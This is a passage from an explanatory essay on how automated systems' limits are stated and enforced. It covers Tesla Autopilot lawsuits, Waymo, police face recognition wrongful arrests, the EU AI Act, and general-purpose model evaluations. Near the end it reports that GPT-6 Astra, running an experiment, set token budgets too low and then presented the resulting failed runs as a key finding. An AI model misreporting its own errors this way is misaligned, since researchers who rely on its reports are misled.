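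Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. In July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as "pending".

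The appeal may partly depend on how much credit Tesla gets for its warnings. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that federal judges have to follow that decision.

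### A driverless service that cannot leave its area

Waymo runs driverless taxis in parts of several US cities. Its software keeps the cars within areas the company has mapped and approved, so passengers cannot get a ride to a destination outside them. This limit works without anyone having to read a manual, and passengers cannot override it by pressing a pedal.

But a car can still make mistakes inside its area. In November 2026 CBT News reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses. In the US, drivers must generally stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. Waymo had finished a software fix in November 2025, but according to NHTSA most of the incidents happened afterwards.

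School buses are common on city streets, so these failures occurred in conditions that the service has to handle. A map can keep a car out of places where it was never meant to drive, but it cannot ensure that the car drives well in the permitted area. A company that relies too heavily on the boundary may test less inside it.

The University of York's guidance recommends adding restrictions when a developer cannot show that a system is safe enough within its existing domain. For instance, Waymo could keep its cars off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day until tests show that a fix works. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because school buses also stop far from schools.

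### Does a warning make the driver responsible?

Tesla mainly argues that the driver of a Level 2 car is in charge. It accepts SAE's definition of the operational design domain, but points out that under SAE's guidance the driver decides when to use the system. It also argues that almost any safety feature, including the seatbelt, may encourage a few reckless people to take risks. A company that has to pay whenever someone misuses such a feature may decide not to offer it.

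The business groups make similar arguments and add that more warnings would lead people to ignore all of them. They are probably right, but this weakens the case for relying on the manual. If drivers skip long lists of warnings, a company can't expect one sentence in such a list to stop them from using driver assistance on county roads.

NHTSA disagreed in 2022, writing that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design. Tesla had good reason to foresee misuse. Its logs recorded McGee's lockouts, and in a survey it commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of drivers believed this across the two million recalled US cars, with one driver each, that would be about 140,000 people.

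A warning alone is much harder to justify when the danger is mainly to people other than the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and that the jury did not blame Tesla. Benavides Leon, however, was a bystander standing beside a parked car. A driver who ignores a warning has at least had a chance to read it, but a bystander has agreed to nothing and depends entirely on the driver obeying it.

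The best argument against blocking Autosteer on unsuitable roads is that it might cause more crashes than it prevents. Tesla says that Autopilot makes driving safer, and that a block would take this benefit away from careful drivers. Suppose that on undivided roads there are 200 crashes per 100 million miles without Autosteer. With it, attentive drivers have 150 and inattentive ones 600. If a share *s* of the miles with Autosteer are inattentive, the crash rate is

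150 × (1 − *s*) + 600 × *s* = 150 + 450*s*.

This reaches 200 when *s* is about 11%. A block would therefore prevent more crashes than it causes, and so save lives, only if drivers are inattentive for more than about 11% of these miles. These figures are invented, and gaps in Tesla's crash data make the real ones hard to obtain.

A carmaker should enforce a limit when its software can reliably detect the condition, it knows that drivers ignore the warning, and it has no good evidence that a block would do more harm. By that test, Tesla should have blocked Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road. It already restricted the car's speed by road type, and it had a record of drivers not paying attention. Tesla could have argued that Autosteer made such roads safer, but its own manual told drivers not to use it there. If Tesla had evidence of a benefit, it could have published that evidence and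 changed the manual.

The result of the same test is less clear for rain and ice, which software detects less reliably than the type of road. Blocking the system in every shower would annoy drivers and might disable it when it was working well. A carmaker could instead lower the maximum speed as grip or visibility gets worse, and block activation only in severe conditions.

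## Police face recognition: "a lead, not evidence"

Police use face recognition to put a name to a face in a photograph, usually a still from a security camera. Many police policies allow officers to investigate the person named, but not to arrest them on the match alone. A car can be designed not to steer itself on the wrong kind of road, but face recognition software can't enforce this limit because it has no information about whether a detective looked for other evidence.

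### How a search returns the wrong person

The software turns the search photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares this list with the lists for photographs in a database, such as mug shots, gives each comparison a similarity score, and ranks the results. Police have traditionally had the software return a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these algorithms.

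If the person in the photograph is not in the database, the software still returns its eight or 50 candidates, all of them wrong. The mushroom app that could name only 84 species had the same problem. The scores are a poor guide to whether a candidate is right. NIST warns against reading them as probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale.

Suppose that 40% of the people police search for have a photograph in the database, and that the software ranks the right person first in 95% of those cases. The top candidate is then right in

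0.40 × 0.95 = 38%

of searches. A perfect algorithm would raise this only to 40%. The detective can't tell which searches are hopeless, because that would require knowing who the person is.

### The limit in police policies

Detroit police must print a warning on every match report that the result serves "only as an investigative lead" and is not a positive identification, under the settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* contains the same phrase. Detroit's warning also gives reasons for this limit, including poor images and the chance that the suspect is not in the database.

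The limit would make sense even if the software never made a mistake. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how Miami police investigating a fraudulent $36,000 cheque correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's security video. But a bank investigator had sent them the wrong clip, and Vernau, who had only cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque, spent three days in jail.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

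In 2018 a shoplifter stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained examiner picked an expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police then put Williams in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same video.

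The ACLU, which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective's warrant application left out facts that would have revealed how unreliable both steps were. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours. Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time of the search.

In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). It did not admit liability, but it accepted new rules that address most of what went wrong.

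| Detroit's rule | What happened to Williams |
|---|---|
| Police may search only in cases of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion | The crime was shoplifting |
| An arrest needs independent, reliable evidence besides a match and a line-up | Police had no such evidence |
| A line-up needs an independent reason to suspect the person, and a witness who saw the culprit in person | The suspicion came from the match, and the contractor had seen only the video |
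| The match report, with the original search image, any edits and any flaws, must accompany a warrant request | The detective left out facts that cast doubt on the match |

Examiners must also disclose how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If the database holds six photographs of the candidate and the search returned only one, the five it missed are a reason for doubt. Two examiners and a supervisor have to approve each lead, and two commanding officers have to approve any arrest that follows. Officers who break the policy face dismissal. The city also agreed to audit arrests back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

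### How often police cross the boundary

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had checked the matches. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The share of the 40 departments that made such arrests is therefore between 38% (15) and 80% (32), depending on how many of the 17 did so.

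These figures count departments that broke the rule at least once, so they don't show how often matches are wrong. In Florence, Kentucky, police had arrested four people without corroboration; one pleaded guilty and the other cases were still pending. But the Post also found that police had wrongfully arrested eight people after a match. It concluded that basic checks, such as alibis or tattoos, would probably have cleared most of them. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

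The number of wrongful arrests is unknown because police rarely disclose their searches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen. The lower count covers only misidentifications, so it would exclude a case like Vernau's.

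Several lawsuits in 2026 concern police treating a face recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail and whose complaint alleges that police in North Dakota did this. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports the same mistake in Florida.

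A federal judge in Kentucky has given this limit some legal force. Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 the judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. Osorio, who still has to prove his case, alleges in his complaint that the department's policy already allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

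### Search images the software was not built for

In the NIST presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) says a face search should succeed if police use a recent leading algorithm, the database includes a photograph of the person taken not too long ago, and nobody has manipulated the search image. The image must also fall within the "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other conditions that the software can handle.

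That range has become wide. In a demonstration, recent algorithms given photographs of Grother in shadow or in full profile still ranked his 2004 portrait ahead of those of 12 million other people. The demonstration used only one person's face, so it doesn't give an error rate, but it shows why an old test of a poor image can be misleading.

Police have used face recognition well outside its intended limits. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law described a New York case in which a still of a suspected beer thief produced no useful matches. Detectives thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, searched with a photograph of Harrelson, and arrested someone from the results. Garvie also found that police edited images, for example by pasting in another person's lips, and that several departments allowed searches with artists' sketches. A search with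 Harrelson's photograph can only find people who look like Harrelson. An edited image has a similar fault because some of the features the software compares belong to someone else.

The manual for the St Louis system called for a high-quality image, but a detective investigating an assault uploaded a blurry still of a man wearing a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. It took him more than two years to clear his name.

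Researchers disagree about how poor image quality affects errors. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested one system on computer-generated faces and found that missed matches rose as images got worse, but false matches were most common near normal quality. Grother, however, shows that images of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores for two different people. NIST concludes that the effect on false matches depends on the algorithm and needs more study.

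A missed match is also dangerous when a detective works from a fixed list of candidates. If a blurred image keeps the culprit off the list, everyone on it is innocent of that crime.

### Errors that differ between groups

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches are more common in some demographic groups than others even in high-quality portraits, while poor lighting can cause missed matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. One cause of the differences in false matches is training data with too few people from some groups. NIST generally finds more false matches among African and Asian faces, women, the old and the very young, though some algorithms show much smaller differences.

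One algorithm wrongly matched photos of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about 1 time in 16,000, compared with about 1 time in 72 for two different Nigerian women over 65.

These rates multiply in a large database. In an invented example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software returns only candidates above a set score. Two different women match once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. The chance that a search for someone who is not in the database returns a false match is roughly

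women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 20%

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.8%

Women are 25 times as likely to cause a false match, even though the database contains far fewer of them. A fixed-length list gives everyone wrong candidates, but the wrong candidates tend to look more convincing when they come from a group with many false matches.

Seven of the eight wrongfully arrested people in the Post's investigation were Black. This fits NIST's results, but eight cases are too few to separate the algorithms' errors from other causes, such as whose photographs police hold and whom they search for.

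### Why a line-up adds so little

Police often follow a match with a photo line-up, but the line-up is not independent of the match. The software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit, so an honest witness may well pick that person even if the match is wrong. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" the witness.

The value of a line-up depends on how much likelier the witness is to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

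odds of guilt after = odds before × P(picked|guilty) ÷ P(picked|innocent).

Suppose there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick guilty suspects 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip, witnesses might pick an innocent one 10% of the time. A positive identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six and raises the probability to 86%. If police found the suspect through a face search, witnesses might pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. The identification then multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the probability to 55%.

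The contractor in the Williams case added even less, having only compared Williams's photograph with the video that produced the match. In the Gatlin case, the victim had a brain injury and said he remembered little. He first leaned towards another man's photograph, then chose Gatlin's after a detective told him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. A judge later threw out the identification.

### The case for the tool

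Police say face recognition has helped solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In a case without suspects, a short list of names can give detectives somewhere to start. Older methods also lead to wrongful convictions. The Post cites a register in which 986 exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness.

So little is disclosed about arrests linked to face recognition that nobody can calculate an error rate. Supporters of the tool called Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, and the known errors are few compared with the hundreds of arrests that the Post had linked to face recognition by 2024. Laboratory accuracy tests don't provide an error rate for arrests either, because they leave out the officer who chooses one face from a list.

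The Capitol investigation is good evidence for using face recognition matches as leads. Federal investigators also collected phone locations and social media posts, and the cases produced more than 1,200 convictions. The investigation does not support the view of Florence's local prosecutor, who told the Post that officers should be free to use common sense when identifying suspects.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

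A written warning alone appears to be the least effective safeguard, since most of the 15 departments had one and ignored it. Bans can also fail. According to the Online News Association's *Arrested by AI*, police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by going through neighbouring agencies.

Human review of the candidates is also weak protection. The examiner who chose Williams was trained, and a second examiner comparing the same two photographs may make the same mistake. In a 2012 study described by the Post, fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match when the computer had put that print at the top of the list. Police could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores before review, but they would need to test whether this helps with faces.

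Technical limits have better support. NIST's tests show that requiring a minimum score reduces false matches but also misses more culprits, and NIST advises setting the minimum for the group with the most false matches. The software would then often return nobody when the culprit is not in the database. It could also reject unsuitable images, as the eye-screening device does, instead of leaving that decision to a detective eager for a match. Neither measure would stop a close lookalike from getting a high score.

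Requiring independent evidence before an arrest helps protect people who merely look like the culprit. In every wrongful arrest the Post examined, police had not connected the person to the crime by other means. This is strong evidence that the rule addresses the right failure, but it doesn't show how many wrongful arrests the rule prevents or how many culprits go free because of it.

The rule also needs someone other than the detective to enforce it. A judge who signs warrants can do this, but only if the application mentions the search. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". When the Post published its investigation, only seven states explicitly required by law that police disclose their use of face recognition. Detroit police must attach the match report to warrant applications, so the judge knows about the search.

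Detroit could also produce the missing evidence on how well the rule works. Its police already give a civilian board weekly figures on searches and leads. If they also reported how many leads other evidence later confirmed or ruled out, and how many remained unresolved, the board could estimate how often a match points to the wrong person.

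## The EU AI Act: limits of use as a legal duty

Detroit's rules on face recognition bind only one police department, while the EU's AI Act will require written limits for all systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The others are listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, policing and access to essential services. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

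Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. In the example below, a fictional company in Porto sells such a model to banks. The model uses 12 months of transactions from an applicant's main bank account to estimate the chance that the applicant will default on a consumer loan within a year.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use intended by its developer (the "provider" in the Act), including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A sales brochure therefore counts as well as the manual, and a disclaimer could hardly undo the claim that the mushroom app can identify what is safe to eat.

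Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An applicant might connect a savings account instead of the one that receives their wages. A bank might score someone who opened an account four months ago. A bank's AI agent might request a score for every customer who asks about an overdraft. The company must consider such uses even if its manual forbids them.

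### Risk management before writing anything down

Under Article 9, the developer must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended, and evaluate the risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks first through design, as far as technically feasible, and then through controls on whatever remains. It must also reduce them by giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

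This order matters for the Porto company because its software can count the months of transactions in an account. If the software can withhold the score from anyone with fewer than 12 months, a sentence in the manual is not enough. Tesla would have had trouble defending its decision to allow Autosteer on Card Sound Road under such a rule, since the car had already identified the type of road.

The wording on misuse has a gap, however. The step that requires "appropriate and targeted" measures refers only to risks from intended use, while a later paragraph on design refers to all the risks the developer has evaluated. A developer could argue from the first passage that it has to assess misuse but not prevent it, although the second passage supports the opposite reading.

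Developers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance, as the airline did with its pass mark for missed complaints. Article 9 sets no thresholds, so developers decide what error rate is acceptable, though an authority may later disagree.

### The file for the authorities

Next, Article 11 requires the company to complete the technical documentation before selling the system and then keep the documentation up to date. It is for the authorities and the independent bodies that assess some systems. Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form that the Commission must provide.

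Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the system's limitations, its accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, the assumptions behind its design, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The developer must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. For example, overall accuracy would be hard to defend as a metric for a credit model, because if 3% of borrowers defaulted, a model that predicted no defaults would be right 97% of the time.

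### What the bank must receive

The instructions for use are the part of the documentation that the bank receives. Article 13 requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table lists their main entries on limits, with invented figures for the Porto model.

| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Estimate the chance of default within 12 months on consumer loans up to €15,000, for applicants with at least 12 months of transactions in the account that receives their main income |
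| Accuracy to expect, and how the developer measured it | On 20,000 later loans, the model predicted 3.1% defaults and 3.2% occurred. Its AUC was 0.78 |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | Short account histories. Among 1,500 borrowers with 6 to 11 months of transactions, the model predicted 3.0% defaults and 5.6% occurred (95% interval 4.4% to 6.8%) |
| Circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including under foreseeable misuse | If an applicant connects an account that does not receive their wages, the model overstates the risk, and the bank may refuse someone who would have repaid |
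| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | For borrowers under 25, the AUC was 0.69, so the score separates safe borrowers from risky ones less well |
| Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Portuguese and Spanish accounts in euros. Untested on joint accounts |

The instructions must also cover human oversight, planned changes, maintenance and the system's expected lifetime, so the boundary gets something like an expiry date.

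These duties go further than the repealed US rule on hospital software, which did not require developers to look for new limitations. Article 13 covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, and Article 9 requires testing. A developer that had never tried its model on short account histories could not leave them out, because it is foreseeable that banks will have new customers.

Article 13 still has no separate entry for uses the developer rules out, or for what to do with the people it excludes. A developer could provide everything on the list without telling a loan officer how to handle a customer who has eight months of transactions. The entry on specific groups also covers only those on which the system is "intended to be used". A developer that excludes newcomers from the intended purpose may therefore escape the duty to report how the model performs on them, unless scoring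 newcomers counts as foreseeable misuse. Annex IV lists accuracy for specific groups without qualification, but Article 13 adds "when appropriate", so an authority may see figures that the bank never receives.

### A bank that ignores the instructions

Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

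Suppose the duties have begun to apply, and a bank uses the Porto model to approve 400 customers with eight months of transactions. The model predicts that 12 will default, but about 22 do. The instructions limited the score to people with 12 months of transactions, so the bank has broken its duty under Article 26. If the instructions had not mentioned account history, the bank would have followed them, and the authorities would ask whether the company knew of the problem or could have foreseen it.

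This changes the incentives that keep limitations out of public model cards, because under the Act leaving out a known weakness moves responsibility from the bank to the developer. But a developer could also be tempted to exclude so many uses that almost any bank would break the instructions somewhere. The requirement that instructions be "complete" and "clear" should rule this out, but an authority would have to object.

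The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the model may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the authority and suspend use. The risk in question is harm to people, so the bank's own losses would probably not be enough to trigger this duty. Wrongly refusing young applicants might be enough, but lenders rarely notice these errors.

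Banks can fulfil the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two. This finding doesn't show that ordinary bank governance would detect a model that wrongly refuses people.

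Article 26 requires a bank to tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, but it does not require the bank to say who the developer tested the system on.

The same article contains a European version of the rule that a face recognition match is "a lead, not evidence". Police may not take a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on a match from recorded images. They must document each search in the police file and report their use every year. They also need authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review in court. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which probably describes the search that led to Robert Williams. The word "solely" also makes the rule weaker than Detroit's,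 which requires evidence besides the match and a line-up. A European officer could argue that a line-up built around the match is enough.

### A bank that becomes the developer

Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. A credit-scoring system can't serve as an example of this change because it is high-risk from the start.

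The Porto company also sells a tool that detects forged loan applications. *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026), a summary of draft Commission guidelines by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud would not count as high-risk. A bank notices that applicants with high fraud scores default more often, even when their documents are genuine, and begins to refuse loans to those above a certain score. The bank is now using the tool to judge creditworthiness, so it has to set up risk management, test the tool for this purpose and write the technical documentation. The Porto company is no longer the legal provider of that system.

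The company must still help. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help can include technical documentation, access for testing, and information on "known limitations and failure modes". For instance, the company may know that the tool gives high fraud scores to people who fill in the form in a second language, which would matter a great deal to a bank that is refusing loans.

But the duty to help disappears if the company has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. The company could therefore withhold the language problem by adding one sentence to the manual. Developers need some protection, because otherwise any customer could demand support for a use the developer had ruled out. Sharing an existing list of known failures takes little effort, however, and applicants bear the consequences if it is withheld. The exception would be easier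 to defend if it covered testing access but not known failures.

A company may also change a system's purpose without noticing. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applicants with its assistant Copilot, but a customer's employee does so anyway. A William Fry lawyer calls the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose a potential "massive time bomb" because the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. It is unclear whether one employee's unauthorised use would be enough to make the employer a provider.

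It is also unclear what happens if a bank uses the Porto credit score to choose whom to hire. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Another rule covers "substantial modification", which includes changes to a system that alter its assessed purpose, but the bank has not changed the model. The bank would at least be ignoring the instructions. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

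### Narrowing the purpose to escape the duties

A developer can try to avoid the high-risk duties by stating a narrower purpose for its system. The Porto company could rename its credit score a "financial wellness indicator" and forbid customers from using it for lending in its terms of service. If banks bought it for lending anyway, they would take on the duties while the company kept the revenue.

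The European Commission responded to this problem in May 2026 with its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the developer's examples, presentation or positioning of the product promote them. Developers should describe any limit clearly, concretely and consistently in all their materials. If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude its high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses.

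In the part on Annex III, the European Commission also says that a developer cannot lower a system's class by adding a loan officer who makes the final decision. Splitting a credit score into several harmless-looking modules would not work either, because authorities would assess them together as one system. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, which a credit score based on someone's transactions almost certainly does.

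A developer that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, shortens the registration form but keeps both duties. These duties do not help with the "wellness indicator", because its developer would claim that the product never belonged on the Annex III list. The developer would therefore register nothing, and an authority would probably learn of the product only from a complaint or its advertising.

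The draft guidelines also leave some gaps in borderline cases. As William Fry notes, a tool that only sets prices is not high-risk, but one that combines pricing with credit scoring is. A developer has an obvious reason to describe a mixed product as mainly fraud detection, with scoring second. The treatment of self-employed people is another gap. The Commission counts them as natural persons, whom the credit rules protect, but one of its examples exempts a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A freelance designer's business income is also the designer's living, so a score based only on business data still affects the designer personally.

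Narrowing a purpose is often honest and useful, and most of the good statements of limits in earlier examples do this. One way to tell honest narrowing from evasion is to ask whether the product would still sell if every customer obeyed the exclusion. A fraud detector would still sell, but a "wellness indicator" that only banks buy, and only for lending, would not. Authorities could check this from customer lists and sales presentations, which are harder to make look compliant than terms of service.

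The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities are still expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### The new dates and the missing standards

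The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and Council blame the delay mainly on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, the Porto company has to work out for itself how to measure accuracy and how many young borrowers to test, and then describe its solution in the technical file. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers some practical help in its *Technical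 documentation guideline*, but the guide is not binding and AESIA expects to revise it as the standards develop.

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to when such support was ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Developers can now plan, but they may have to comply in December 2027 with standards that are new or still unfinished.

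Older systems may be exempt for much longer. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The Porto company could therefore launch its credit score shortly before the cut-off and sell it for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires.

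This exemption gives developers a reason to leave a model unchanged, even though credit models lose accuracy as wages, prices and borrowers change. If retraining on recent loans counts as a significant change, the company can keep its model up to date only by taking on the full duties it is otherwise exempt from. If it does not, the exemption could last almost indefinitely.

### What nobody can know before December 2027

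No authority has yet judged a set of instructions under Article 13. A sentence like "performance may vary for other customer segments" looks neither complete nor clear, but until an authority or court rejects such wording, cautious lawyers may keep using it. Nobody knows how often developers will decide that figures for specific groups are not "appropriate", or how thoroughly they will have to look for a weakness before it counts as unforeseeable.

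It is equally uncertain whether banks will read the instructions. The US office that repealed the model card requirement for hospital software reported no survey of whether anyone had used the cards. European authorities could still plan such a survey. In 2027 they could ask a random sample of banks which limits of their credit models they know and what they do with applicants outside those limits, then ask the same banks again two years later.

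## General-purpose models, whose uses cannot be listed

The Porto company could state its model's limits in a few lines because the model answers one question about one kind of applicant. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no fixed population, type of input or decision. The same model may explain a blood test to a patient, translate a lease for a tenant and repair a bank employee's spreadsheet.

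Nobody could test all these uses the way the airline tested its sentiment model. Suppose a developer divides them into 40 subjects, 25 kinds of task and 20 languages, which makes 20,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate for one combination is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, so the developer would need six million graded answers, and six million more for the next version. US bank supervisors avoided the problem by leaving generative AI out of their guidance on models.

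### Two models with the same score

Developers usually summarise general ability with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that software can mostly grade. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also tested models on its own work, including a round in October 2026 in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, with no human help.

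*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Newer versions followed within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

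A gap like this can arise whenever two models have different strengths. Suppose model A scores 90% on clearly defined tasks and 50% on open-ended ones, while model B scores 70% on both. An index that weights the two kinds equally gives each model 70%. In a job where 80% of the work is open-ended, model A scores

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%,

while model B still scores 70%. Real models have uneven profiles too. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167.

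A buyer who knew the separate scores could reweight them to match the job. But as Hong and colleagues point out, benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so scores for open-ended work may not exist. The models did worse on open-ended work in Epoch's October round.

The 17-point gap does not establish a general ranking either. With eleven tasks and one attempt at each, as in the October round, the result depends a lot on luck, and few companies do the same work as Epoch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. A law firm choosing between the two models would learn most from testing both on its own files.

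The individual mistakes are more useful than the averages for stating limits. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A developer could therefore write: "Before accepting the results of an experiment run by GPT-6 Astra, check how many runs returned no answer, and why." One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but any researcher can follow the instruction.

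Such a list would need constant revision. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first try most of the time. Two weeks after Epoch published those results, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was already describing the next version. He writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. (Recent models do still make simple errors about images, as Humanity's First Exam showed.)

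### Cards, policies and licences

Developers of general-purpose models state the limits of their models in three documents: a system card or model card, a usage policy that sets out what customers may do, and a licence that grants rights to copy, change and redistribute the model. The licence matters most for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The three documents treat medical advice very differently.

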